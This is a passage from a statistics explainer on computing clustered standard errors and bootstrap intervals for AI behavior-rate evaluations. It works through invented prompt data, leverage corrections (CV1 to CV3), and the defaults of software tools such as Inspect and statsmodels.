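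The factor $1-G/P$ is the finite-population correction. It applies only to the first term because testing every prompt eliminates the randomness from choosing prompts but not the randomness of the completions. If $G = P$, the formula reduces to the variance for fixed prompts. If $P$ is much larger than $G$, it approaches the variance for an unlimited population.

In practice, the evaluator can compute the clustered variance and the fixed-prompt variance and take a weighted average:

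$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}} = \left(1-\frac{G}{P}\right)\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{clustered}} + \frac{G}{P}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

Abadie and colleagues derive the same kind of weighting for treatment effects, using the share of clusters sampled as the weight. They present it as a correction to the belief that researchers must cluster fully or not at all. The table applies the formula to the invented data.

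| Size of the list | Share tested | Standard error (points) | 95% normal interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0.75 | 10.5 to 13.5% |
| 21 | 95% | 1.3 | 9.4 to 14.6% |
| 25 | 80% | 2.4 | 7.3 to 16.7% |
| 40 | 50% | 3.7 | 4.8 to 19.2% |
| 100 | 20% | 4.6 | 3.0 to 21.0% |
| 400 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.2 to 21.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 5.1 | 2.0 to 22.0% |

Leaving a single prompt untested raises the standard error from 0.75 to 1.3 points, because that prompt might also have a rate of 80%. The correction makes little difference once the list has more than a few hundred prompts.

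The finite population correction requires a random sample. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, reviewed 154 test cases by hand and used 60 of them to study whether models overlook errors in certain parts of a table. They chose 12 cases for each of five types of error, all with rows they could rearrange as the experiment required. That design is sensible for the experiment, but the 60 cases are not a random sample of the 154, so the correction factor $1-60/154$ does not apply.

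The corrected interval also applies only to prompts on the list. If the 40 prompts on the list are examples of a wider kind of request, and the evaluator who tested 20 of them wants to generalize to that kind, the evaluator should leave the correction out.

### Safety prompts are rarely a random sample

Evaluators rarely draw safety prompts at random. They write them by hand, have a model generate them, or collect prompts that made earlier models fail. It is therefore fair to ask what a standard error that assumes random sampling means here. The answer depends on where the prompts came from.

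Prompts that a model generates can come close to a true random sample. If the evaluator sends a generator the same instruction 20 times in separate conversations, the results are 20 independent draws from the population of prompts that the generator might write in response to that instruction. If the evaluator asks once for a list of 20 prompts, the prompts are not independent, because each one depends on those before it. If the generator writes ten prompts for each of several seed topics, the independent unit is the topic, provided the evaluator chose the topics independently. Filtering the results changes the population but does not necessarily make the draws dependent.

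For prompts written by hand, the population is the hypothetical set of prompts that the same people might have written from the same brief on another day. A clustered interval then estimates how much the rate would vary between sets written this way. The clustered standard error can be too large because writers often deliberately spread their prompts over different kinds of misbehavior. If a second set would cover the same kinds, the differences between kinds would not vary from set to set, but the standard error includes them as chance variation. It can also be too small because writers reuse their own ideas and phrases, so 20 prompts by one person may resemble each other in ways that prompts by 20 people would not.

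Selection for past failures does more damage, because it moves the estimate itself. Suppose an evaluator tries each candidate prompt once and keeps only those that produce the misbehavior. A prompt with rate $p_i$ passes this filter with probability $p_i$, so the average rate among the prompts that pass is

$$\frac{E[p_i^2]}{E[p_i]} = p + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{p}.$$

For a large pool of candidate prompts whose rates are distributed like the 20 invented ones, the average rate is 12% before the filter and 53.5% after it. Discarding the pilot completions and sampling 50 new ones per prompt would not change these averages. A clustered interval around 53.5% would be valid for prompts that pass the filter, and could be very narrow if there were many of them, but it would be useless for estimating the average rate in the original pool. The eight selected misalignment questions that Nadaf discusses have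 a higher rate than the preregistered ones, which may be a milder form of the same effect. No standard error computed from those eight could have revealed the gap.

Clustered intervals are still useful when nobody sampled the prompts, because they show how much the result depends on which prompts happened to be in the set. An evaluator can defend applying the interval to further prompts from the same source if they report who or what wrote the prompts, from which instructions, and what they discarded.

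The interval doesn't estimate the rate of misbehavior in deployment, which depends on what users send. A 12% rate would mean 120 incidents per million conversations if prompts like the 20 invented ones make up one in 1,000 conversations, but only about one if they make up one in 100,000. The clustered interval of 2 to 22% covers only the uncertainty about the rate on such prompts, and the hundredfold uncertainty about their share of traffic is much larger. To estimate a deployment rate, the evaluator would have to sample prompts from real use, or at least estimate how common each kind of prompt is and weight the rates accordingly.

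### Choosing what counts as a cluster

So far each prompt has been its own cluster, which is right only if the evaluator obtained the prompts independently. Often the prompts are related. Suppose that the 20 invented prompts turn out to be five requests, each in four versions, with these rates:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Version D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 80% | 40% | 8% | 0% | 32% |
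| Request 2 | 60% | 30% | 4% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Request 3 | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Request 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 31.2% | 14.4% | 2.4% | 0% | 12% |

If the versions are paraphrases that the evaluator wrote separately for each request, then completions belong to prompts and prompts belong to requests. For levels that nest in this way, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, advise clustering at the highest one. In an evaluation, that means the highest level at which the evaluator sampled independently. Here it is the request. The five request means have a standard deviation of 14.8 points, and dividing by $\sqrt 5$ gives a standard error of 6.6 points instead of 5.1. (With only five clusters, multiplying it by 1.96 would still give too short an interval.)

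The same reasoning applies to prompts built from templates and to several questions about one scenario. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the 60 test cases come from 29 tasks, which use 21 source tables. The researchers arranged the rows of each case in 15 ways, so each model produced 900 results in each testing mode, an average of about 43 per source table. For a claim about tables in general, the cluster should be the source table.

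If every prompt runs under the same system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message), the highest level has only one member, and no method can estimate from the data how much the rate would vary under other system prompts. The result then holds for that system prompt, which the evaluator should report as a condition of the test.

When the right level is uncertain, clustering too finely and clustering too coarsely have different consequences. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that clustering too finely leaves out real correlations between the small clusters, which makes intervals too short. The problem gets worse as a study collects more data from the same number of clusters. Clustering too coarsely means estimating correlations that are actually zero, which makes intervals longer than necessary. When there are few clusters, these longer intervals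 can still miss the true value too often.

There are two common rules of thumb for choosing the level at which to cluster. One is to cluster at the coarsest feasible level, which works well if there are enough clusters but can be risky if there are few. The other is to use whichever level gives the largest standard error, which protects better against false precision. Formal tests of the level also exist, but a test can miss real coarse clustering, and an evaluator who relies on it will then report an interval that is too short. For safety claims, where false precision is usually the worse mistake, the largest standard error seems the better default.

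An evaluator can also compute the intervals at two levels. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) do this in *MISLEADQA* for 959 multiple-choice questions that test whether misleading text can make a model abandon a correct answer. The six models they tested switched to the wrong answer suggested by the text in 29.3% of the cases they had previously answered correctly when the text was a true statement about the wrong year, place or person, and in 75.4% when it was a false statement.

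The 959 questions form 489 clusters. Four hundred of the questions ask about minimum wages in US states and come from 44 data series, so all the questions about one state belong to one cluster. Another 192 questions concern people or things that share a name, and each of these is its own cluster. The paper computes its intervals by resampling whole clusters at random. It then repeats the calculation with 132 coarser groups, which also join questions that share documents or sources of wrong answer options. This raises the average group size from about two questions to more than seven. The coarser intervals in such a check are safer to report if they are clearly wider than the finer ones, but if the widths are about the same, this sharing has little effect on precision.

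All of this uncertainty is about questions outside the data set. The models answered with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable option, so a second run on the same 959 questions should produce the same answers. A confidence interval for these questions alone would therefore have zero width.

### When two factors cross

Suppose the four versions in the table are system prompts instead of paraphrases, and every request is tested under each. Completions can then resemble each other because they share a request or because they share a system prompt, and neither factor is nested in the other. Clustering by request would treat the completions for requests 1 and 2 under system prompt A as independent, although both requests have high rates there and the system prompt may be the reason.

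Cameron and colleagues solve this with two-way clustering. The variance of an average is a sum over pairs of observations, and ordinary clustering keeps the pairs that share a cluster and sets the rest to zero. The two-way version keeps every pair that shares a cluster on either factor. Adding the two one-way variances would count pairs that share both factors twice, so the formula subtracts them once:

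$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{two-way}} = \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{request}} + \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{system}} - \widehat{\mathrm{Var}}_{\text{request and system}}.$$

Clustering the invented data by request gives a variance of 43.8 squared percentage points, clustering by system prompt gives 50.9, and clustering by the combination of the two, which is the individual prompt, gives 26.2. The two-way variance is the sum of the first two minus the third, or 68.5, so the standard error is 8.3 points. Clustering by the combination alone gives the original standard error of 5.1 points. Evaluators can easily confuse the two procedures, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that their assumptions are "radically different", because clustering by the combination treats all 20 cells of the table as independent.

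The method relies on having many clusters on both factors, so five requests and four system prompts are far too few. With few clusters, the subtraction can produce a negative variance. Cameron and colleagues found that this is rare and happens mostly in data that did not need clustering on both factors. They suggest using the larger of the one-way standard errors instead, which here would be 7.1 points. MacKinnon and colleagues mention leaving out the subtracted term, which is valid in large samples under some assumptions.

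An evaluator needs to cluster by a crossed factor only to generalize beyond its observed values. If a company uses exactly four system prompts and the evaluator tested all four, a repeat of the study would use the same four. Clustering by request is then sufficient, and the standard error is 6.6 points. The MGSM benchmark, with its 250 problems in ten languages, has the same structure. Miller clusters by problem, so his standard error measures how much the score might change with other problems in the same ten languages. A claim about languages in general would also require clustering by language, and ten languages would be a small sample.

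## How is a clustered standard error computed?

Once the evaluator has decided what counts as a cluster, they can compute a clustered standard error using only the number of completions in each cluster and the number of those that show the behavior. They do not have to estimate the ICC.

### From residuals to a standard error

Let $y_{ij}$ be the grade (0 or 1) of completion $j$ of prompt $i$, and let $m_i$ be the number of completions of that prompt. The calculation has five steps:

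1. Subtract the overall rate from each grade to get the completion's residual, $e_{ij} = y_{ij} - \hat p$.
2. Add up the residuals within each prompt to get the prompt's total, $T_i$.
3. Square each total.
4. Add the squares over all prompts.
5. Divide by $N^2$ and take the square root.

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G} T_i^2}, \qquad T_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} (y_{ij}-\hat p).$$

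In the invented data, the overall rate is 12%, so a completion with the misbehavior has a residual of 0.88 and one without it has a residual of −0.12. For the prompt with 40 occurrences in 50 completions, the residuals sum to $40 \times 0.88 - 10 \times 0.12 = 34$. This sum equals the prompt's 40 occurrences minus the 6 expected at the overall rate.

| Occurrences in 50 completions | Total of residuals | Square |
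|---|---|---|
| 0 (12 prompts) | −6 each | 36 each, 432 together |
| 1 | −5 | 25 |
| 2 | −4 | 16 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 | 9 | 81 |
| 20 | 14 | 196 |
| 30 | 24 | 576 |
| 40 | 34 | 1,156 |

The squares add up to 2,490. Dividing by $1{,}000^2$ gives 0.00249, and the square root is 5.0 percentage points. The two prompts with the most occurrences account for 70% of the sum.

The naive standard error is computed from the same residuals, but by squaring each one before adding. For the prompt with 40 occurrences, the 50 squared residuals add up to 31, whereas adding the residuals first and then squaring the total gives 1,156. Over all 1,000 completions, the squared residuals add up to 105.6, which gives the naive standard error of 1.0 points. If the completions were independent, positive and negative residuals would mostly cancel within each prompt, and both methods would give about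 the same answer. On a harmless prompt, however, all 50 residuals are −0.12, so none of them cancel.

### Why squared totals estimate the variance

The error in the estimated rate is a sum of errors from the separate prompts:

$$\hat p - p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}(y_{ij}-p)\right].$$

The bracketed sums belong to different prompts, so they are independent, and the variance of their total is the sum of their variances. Each has mean zero, so its variance is the expected value of its square. The formula replaces that expected value with the observed square, and the unknown $p$ with $\hat p$. The square of a single bracketed sum is a very poor estimate of that sum's variance, but the formula adds the squares across prompts, and with many prompts their errors largely average out.

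Squaring a prompt's total multiplies every residual by itself and by every other residual of the same prompt. With 50 completions, that makes 50 squares and 2,450 products of different completions. Miller writes the formula with these two parts separated:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{naive}}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j} e_{ij}\,e_{ik}.$$

In the invented data, the first part is 0.00011 and the second is 0.00238. Miller's version differs from the five steps only in that its naive variance divides by $N-1$ instead of $N$, which here raises the standard error by about 0.0001 percentage points.

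Miller describes the result as a "sliding scale" between two extremes. If completions of the same prompt are uncorrelated, the products cancel on average and the naive standard error remains. If completions of the same prompt always have the same outcome and every prompt has the same number of completions, the variance becomes $\hat p(1-\hat p)/G$, as if the evaluator had sampled each prompt once. He notes that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models used the one-proportion formula for all of its scores, so its intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks, which have several questions per passage, are probably too narrow.

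Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger published a general form of the formula in 1986 for medical studies that measure the same patients repeatedly. A patient's measurements resemble each other in the same way as a prompt's completions. Economists, including MacKinnon and colleagues, usually present the formula as a property of regression. The general formula is called the sandwich estimator because one matrix appears on both sides of another. A behavior rate is the coefficient in a regression of the grades on a constant, and for that regression the general formula reduces to the five steps above.

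Survey statisticians had already derived the same result by linearization. If clusters differ in size, the pooled rate is a ratio of two random totals, the number of occurrences and the number of completions. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates this ratio using a sum over clusters of $X_i - p\,m_i$, where $X_i$ is the number of occurrences for prompt $i$. Replacing $p$ with $\hat p$ in each term gives the total $T_i$ again.

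### The shortcut for equal numbers of completions

If every prompt has $m$ completions, then $T_i = m(\hat p_i - \hat p)$ and $N = Gm$, so the $m$ cancels:

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i T_i^2 = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_i(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2.$$

Multiplying by $G/(G-1)$ turns the right-hand side into the ordinary sample variance of the prompt rates divided by the number of prompts. The clustered standard error is then the textbook standard error of a mean, which is the sample standard deviation of the 20 prompt rates divided by $\sqrt{20}$. This is why it is safe to average each prompt's completions first, as Miller recommends for repeated answers.

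For the invented data, the factor 20/19 raises the standard error from 5.0 to 5.1 points, which matches the earlier result from the between-prompt and within-prompt variances. The evaluator does not need to estimate those variances separately, because the spread of the observed prompt rates already includes the noise from sampling a limited number of completions.

### What the formula assumes and what it leaves free

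The key assumption is that the totals of different clusters are uncorrelated. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the formula puts almost no restriction on correlations within a cluster, which may differ between pairs of completions and between prompts. The design effect $1+(m-1)\rho$, which economists call the Moulton factor, is more restrictive because it assumes the same correlation for every pair.

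Suppose the evaluator samples 25 completions of each prompt on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, and a prompt's completions from the same day resemble each other more than those from different days. The clustered standard error is still valid. But if the provider updates the model on Monday night, the Tuesday completions of all the prompts shift together. This creates a correlation between prompts that clustering by prompt doesn't account for.

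Correlations within a cluster can also be negative. If the evaluator asks for 50 answers in one conversation and tells the model to vary them, an answer that shows the behavior may make the next one less likely to show it. The residuals in that cluster then cancel more than they would if the answers were independent, and the clustered standard error can be smaller than the naive one.

The five steps also work for grades other than 0 and 1. If a grader scores the severity of each completion on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean severity replaces the rate. The expression $\hat p(1-\hat p)/N$ would be wrong for such scores even without clustering, and Miller notes that it tends to give too large a standard error.

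The formula also needs many clusters, because it replaces each cluster's variance with a single squared total of its residuals. With few clusters, these squared totals are too small on average because each cluster pulls the estimated rate toward its own. In the extreme case of one cluster, the standard error is zero, because residuals from an overall mean add up to zero. Intervals for few prompts therefore need a corrected standard error and critical values from the t distribution instead of 1.96.

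### CV1, CV2 and CV3

There are three common corrections. MacKinnon and colleagues call them CV1, CV2 and CV3, and much software calls them CR1, CR2 and CR3. All three enlarge the squared totals, but CV2 and CV3 also take account of how much each prompt influences the estimate. For a single rate, that influence is the prompt's share of all completions, $h_i = m_i/N$, which statisticians call its leverage. The three variances are

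$$\mathrm{CV}_1 = \frac{G}{G-1}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i T_i^2,$$

$$\mathrm{CV}_2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\frac{T_i^2}{1-h_i},$$

$$\mathrm{CV}_3 = \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\frac{T_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

These are simplified versions of regression formulas. In a regression with $k$ coefficients, the CV1 factor is $\frac{G(N-1)}{(G-1)(N-k)}$, which becomes $G/(G-1)$ for a single mean because $k$ is 1. CV2 and CV3 transform each cluster's residuals with a matrix, which is $I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}'/N$ for a single mean. Multiplying a vector of ones by this matrix shrinks it by the factor $1-h_i$, so CV2 divides the cluster's total by $\sqrt{1-h_i}$ and CV3 divides it by $1-h_i$.

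If all prompts have the same number of completions, every $h_i$ is $1/G$ and $1-h_i$ is $(G-1)/G$. CV2 then multiplies the sum of squares by $G/(G-1)$, exactly as CV1 does. CV3 multiplies it by

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\left(\frac{G}{G-1}\right)^2 = \frac{G}{G-1}.$$

The three corrections therefore give the same result for a single rate when every prompt has the same number of completions, and that result is 5.1 points for the invented data. An evaluator has to choose among them only if the number of completions varies across prompts.

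CV3 is a jackknife, a method that recomputes the estimate with one cluster left out at a time. If $\hat p_{(-i)}$ is the rate without prompt $i$, a little algebra gives $\hat p-\hat p_{(-i)} = T_i/(N-m_i)$, and so

$$\mathrm{CV}_3 = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_i\left(\hat p-\hat p_{(-i)}\right)^2.$$

An evaluator can compute CV3 this way without any matrices, and the individual differences also show which prompts matter most to the result.

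Bell and McCaffrey proposed CV2 and CV3 in 2002. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, CV1 is still by far the most widely used, but simulations since 2002 suggest that CV3 typically gives the most reliable tests, although they are sometimes too cautious. Survey researchers use related corrections. *Robust variance estimators for generalized regression estimators in cluster samples*, a Statistics Canada paper, extends leverage adjustments to two-stage samples, where researchers select clusters and then units within them. It also shows that some of its estimators are related to the jackknife that deletes one cluster at a time.

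### When one prompt has most of the completions

Suppose an evaluator has four prompts with 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions, and the misbehavior appears in 0%, 10%, 20% and 60% of them, respectively. There are 45 occurrences in 100 completions, so the pooled rate is 45%. The prompts' totals, meaning each prompt's occurrences minus the number expected at the pooled rate, are −4.5, −3.5, −2.5 and 10.5.

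The first column of the table gives the standard error of the pooled rate by each method. The other two columns give each method's average estimated variance, over many repetitions of a study with these numbers of completions, as a percentage of the true variance. The second column assumes independent completions, and the third assumes an ICC of 0.47, the value in the main invented data set. These percentages follow from the formulas if every completion has the same variance and every pair of completions from one prompt has the same correlation.

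| Method | Standard error in the example | Variance captured, ICC 0 | Variance captured, ICC 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.05 | 99% | 3% |
| Clustered, unadjusted | 0.12 | 48% | 20% |
| CV1 | 0.14 | 64% | 26% |
| CV2 | 0.20 | 100% | 47% |
| CV3 | 0.31 | 200% | 103% |

The three standard errors differ mostly because of the fourth prompt. Its rate of 60% is 50 points above the 10% rate of the other three together. Because it supplies 70% of the completions, it has high leverage and pulls the pooled rate up to 45%, so its residuals average only 15 points, or 30% of the gap. The unadjusted formula uses these residuals unchanged, and CV1 increases every prompt's squared residual sum by one third. CV3 divides the fourth prompt's residuals by 0.3, which brings their average back to 50 points. Leaving out the fourth prompt would lower the pooled rate by 35 points, to 10%, while leaving out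 any other prompt would change it by at most 5 points.

CV2 is exactly right on average if the completions are independent, but then the evaluator would not need to cluster. At an ICC of 0.47, CV2 estimates less than half of the true variance and CV1 only about a quarter, while CV3 is nearly correct. If the ICC is zero, CV3 makes the standard error about 41% too large on average. Evaluators cluster because they expect correlation, so CV3 seems the better choice for very uneven data.

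A normal interval based on CV3 would extend from below 0% to above 100%. This width reflects the evidence fairly well, because the evaluator has measured one prompt precisely and has only small samples from three others, which is very little information about a population of prompts.

### Pooled rates and averages of prompt rates

The simple average of the four prompt rates is 22.5%, half the pooled rate. The two averages generally estimate different quantities. The pooled rate gives each completion the same weight, so a prompt with seven times as many completions counts seven times as much, while the simple average weights all prompts equally.

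Pooling makes sense if the number of completions reflects how common a prompt is. For example, if the clusters are users in a chat log and the claim is about the share of all responses that show the behavior, a user with 70 responses should count for more than one with 10. Usually, though, the numbers differ for unrelated reasons, such as requests timing out, a grader returning no readable verdict, or the evaluator taking extra samples from prompts that look interesting. The average of prompt rates is then the better estimate of how often the model shows the behavior on a typical prompt.

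Sampling extra completions from interesting prompts can be especially misleading. Suppose the evaluator in the main example had sampled another 50 completions from each of the eight prompts that produced the misbehavior, and each prompt had produced it at the same rate as before. The total would be 240 occurrences in 1,400 completions, and the pooled rate would rise from 12% to 17% without any change in the model. The average of the prompt rates would still be 12%.

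The evaluator computes the standard error for the average of prompt rates by treating the rates as the data, just as with equal numbers of completions. For the four prompts, the standard error is 13.1 points. CV1, CV2 and CV3 agree here because every prompt now has the same leverage. The formula also accounts for the extra noise in rates based on few completions, since that noise is part of the spread of the observed rates.

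If the number of completions is unrelated to a prompt's rate, the pooled rate and the average of prompt rates estimate the same population rate, so we can choose the more precise one. For four prompts with 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions, the pooled rate has about half the variance of the average of prompt rates if the completions are independent. If the ICC is 1, it has about twice the variance, because it depends so much on one prompt. The two are equally precise at an ICC of about 0.03. The ICCs from real evaluations described earlier were mostly well above this, so when completion counts are this uneven, the average of prompt rates would usually be more precise as well as easier to interpret.

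### Software and its defaults

Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls an item in the data set a "sample" and a repetition of it an "epoch". In the usual setup, each prompt is a sample and its completions are the epochs. UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect by default averages the epochs of each sample before it computes metrics. The metric `stderr()` therefore uses the prompt rates, and for the invented data it gives 5.1 points even when no cluster variable is specified.

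If the evaluator turns off this averaging with `--no-epochs-reducer`, `stderr()` receives all 1,000 grades separately and returns the naive standard error of 1.0 percentage points. The evaluator can also replace the mean with a different summary, which changes the rate itself. Taking the most common grade for each prompt ("mode") would change the rate in the invented example from 12% to 10%, because the model misbehaves more than half the time on only two prompts. Taking the highest grade ("max") would give 40%, because the model misbehaves at least once on eight prompts.

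The `stderr` metric has an optional `cluster` argument, which names a label stored with each sample. Its default is `None`, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference, so evaluators have to request clustering by template or scenario themselves. The guide's example, `stderr(cluster="category")`, clusters a science benchmark's questions by category, which makes sense only for a claim that extends to other categories.

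Inspect can also produce unequal numbers of scored completions per prompt. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that since July, Inspect's model-graded scorers leave a completion unscored, rather than marking it incorrect, if they cannot find a grade in the grader's output. The default averaging skips unscored completions, so the result is still an average of prompt rates. The `frequency()` metric, which reports the share of completions with each label, instead counts every scored completion equally and so gives a pooled rate.

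In Python's statsmodels library, an evaluator can compute a clustered standard error by regressing the grades on a constant and setting `cov_type="cluster"`, with the prompt labels as groups. Without that setting, the library gives an ordinary standard error. The clustered option applies the CV1 correction by default. Running the regression on the 1,000 separate grades gives the clustered standard error of the pooled rate. An evaluator who wants the average of prompt rates can instead pass one rate per prompt.

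The R package clubSandwich offers a wider choice. Its *vcovCR* documentation lists an unadjusted version, CR0, and the corrections CR1, CR1p, CR1S, CR2 and CR3. CR1p and CR1S differ from CR1 only in how they allow for the number of regression coefficients, so the three are identical for a single rate. Some Stata commands use CR1S by default. For models fitted with R's `lm_robust` function, clubSandwich takes the clusters and the type of correction from the fitted model unless the user specifies them (*Cluster-robust variance-covariance matrix for an estimatr::lm_robust object*).

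Documentation often omits the exact factor. The Inspect reference does not state whether `stderr(cluster=...)` multiplies by $G/(G-1)$, and the clubSandwich documentation describes CR3 only as an approximation to the jackknife, so it is unclear whether CR3 includes the factor $(G-1)/G$. An evaluator can check which factor the software uses by running it on two prompts with the same number of completions, where every completion for one prompt shows the behavior and none for the other does. CV1, CV2 and CV3 as defined above all give a standard error of 0.50 on this data set, while the unadjusted formula gives 0.35 and CV3 without its factor gives 0.71.

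## How does resampling prompts differ from resampling completions?

The clustered standard error comes from a formula for an average. With the bootstrap, an evaluator instead draws many artificial data sets from the observed one, recomputes the estimate in each, and measures how much it varies. Davison, Hinkley and Young call the idea behind this the plug-in rule, because the analyst substitutes an estimated distribution for the unknown one. Here the tested prompts stand in for the population of prompts. The result depends heavily on whether the evaluator redraws prompts or completions.

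### The cluster bootstrap

If the prompts are the independent units, the evaluator should redraw whole prompts:

1. Draw $G$ prompts at random from the $G$ tested prompts, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Take all the completions of each drawn prompt. A prompt drawn twice contributes its completions twice.
3. Compute the behavior rate in this resample.
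4. Repeat the first three steps several thousand times.
5. Use the standard deviation of the resampled rates as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In the invented data, the prompt with 40 occurrences is missing from 36% of resamples. It appears once in 38%, twice in 19% and three or more times in the rest. Each copy adds four percentage points to the resampled rate. The resamples imitate drawing a new set of 20 prompts, which might include no prompts with that many occurrences or might include two.

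If the evaluator instead pools all 1,000 grades and draws 1,000 of them with replacement, each draw has a 12% chance of showing the behavior, independent of the other draws. The resampled rates have a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points and mostly fall between 10% and 14%, so this method only reproduces the naive interval.

With only three of the invented prompts, whose rates are 0%, 30% and 60%, we can list every resample. There are $3^3 = 27$ equally likely ways to draw three prompts in order with replacement.

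| Prompts drawn, in any order | Number of resamples | Resampled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0, 0, 30 | 3 | 10% |
| 0, 30, 30 or 0, 0, 60 | 6 | 20% |
| 0, 30, 60 or 30, 30, 30 | 7 | 30% |
| 30, 30, 60 or 0, 60, 60 | 6 | 40% |
| 30, 60, 60 | 3 | 50% |
| 60, 60, 60 | 1 | 60% |

The standard deviation of these 27 rates is 14.1 points. Redrawing the 150 completions from one pool would give a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The lowest and highest resamples each have a probability of 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. The percentile interval therefore covers the full range, from 0% to 60%.

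With 20 prompts there are about $10^{26}$ ordered resamples, so the evaluator has to draw some of them at random. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest 9,999 resamples, or even 99,999, unless computing time is a concern. For the invented data, the lower end of the interval would have a random error of about 0.3 points with 2,000 resamples and about 0.13 points with 9,999.

For a plain rate, though, the evaluator doesn't need to draw anything to find the standard error. With equal numbers of completions, each draw picks one of the $G$ observed prompt rates with equal probability, and the resampled rate is the average of $G$ such draws. Its variance is therefore

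$$\mathrm{Var}^* = \frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2,$$

where the star marks a variance over resamples. This is the unadjusted clustered variance, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points for the invented data. Simulation would only add random error to this figure, so for a plain rate there is little reason to depart from Miller's recommendation to compute the standard error directly.

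Like the unadjusted formula, the cluster bootstrap therefore performs poorly with few prompts. If the behavior never occurred, every resample has a rate of zero, so the interval has no width.

Another problem is that resamples differ in size when prompts have unequal numbers of completions. In the earlier example, with 10, 10, 10 and 70 completions for the four prompts, a resample can contain anywhere from 40 to 280 completions. The prompt with 70 completions, which has a rate of 60%, is missing from 32% of resamples. The pooled rate is at most 20% in those resamples and at least 42% in the others, so a histogram of the resampled rates would show separate clumps with a gap between 20% and 42%. MacKinnon and colleagues advise checking this histogram, because one with several peaks is probably a poor guide to the real sampling distribution. Averaging the prompt rates instead of pooling the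 completions would remove the gap.

### Redrawing completions inside the prompts

An evaluator could also resample completions within each prompt. One way is to keep all 20 prompts and draw 50 completions with replacement from each prompt's 50. Another is to resample the prompts first, then resample completions within each drawn prompt. The table compares these schemes on the invented data.

| What the evaluator redraws | Standard error (points) | What it estimates |
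|---|---|---|
| All completions from one pool | 1.0 | The naive standard error |
| Completions within the 20 fixed prompts | 0.75 | Uncertainty about these prompts only |
| Prompts, keeping their completions | 4.99 | Uncertainty about a population of prompts |
| Prompts, then completions within them | 5.05 | The same, with some noise counted twice |

The two-stage scheme in the last row is appealing because it follows the steps that generated the data. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* illustrates it with hospitals. The analyst resamples hospitals, then patients within hospitals, then measurements within patients, and can draw with or without replacement at each level. Drawing all 50 completions of a prompt without replacement returns the same 50, so the one-stage cluster bootstrap is a special case of the two-stage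 scheme.

Replacement at the second stage makes the variance too large. The observed rates $\hat p_i$ already contain the noise from sampling only $m$ completions per prompt, and redrawing the completions adds that noise again. The variance over two-stage resamples is

$$\mathrm{Var}^*_{\text{two-stage}} = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_i(\hat p_i-\hat p)^2 + \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_i\frac{\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{m}.$$

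Leaving aside the factor $(G-1)/G$, the first sum is on average equal to the true variance, $(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m)/G$. The second sum is on average $\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Gm}$. The two-stage scheme therefore overstates the variance by the factor

$$1+\frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2/m}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/m}.$$

If the prompts do not differ, $\sigma_b^2$ is zero and the factor is $2-1/m$. With 50 completions per prompt, the factor is 1.98 and the interval is 41% too wide. In the invented data, the first sum is 0.00249 and the second is 0.00006, so the variance rises by only 2%. The next table gives the factor for other cases.

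| ICC | 5 completions per prompt | 50 completions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.76 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.02 |

The error is largest when prompts have similar rates, in which case clustering hardly matters. It can also be large at an ordinary ICC if each prompt has few completions. An evaluator can correct it by shrinking the prompt rates toward their mean before the second stage, but keeping each prompt's completions together is simpler.

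Theory supports the one-stage scheme too. In *Bootstrapping clustered data*, Field and Welsh (2007) find that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent estimates, which approach the right answer as the data grow, under both models they study. One is a random-effect model, in which each cluster has its own random deviation from the overall mean, much like the prompt rates here. Statisticians had disagreed about whether resampling works at all for clustered data, and the paper mentions negative conclusions by Peter McCullagh. The paper adds that criteria based on the distribution of the resampled observations are not much use for judging consistency, so a resample that looks more like real data need not give a better standard error.

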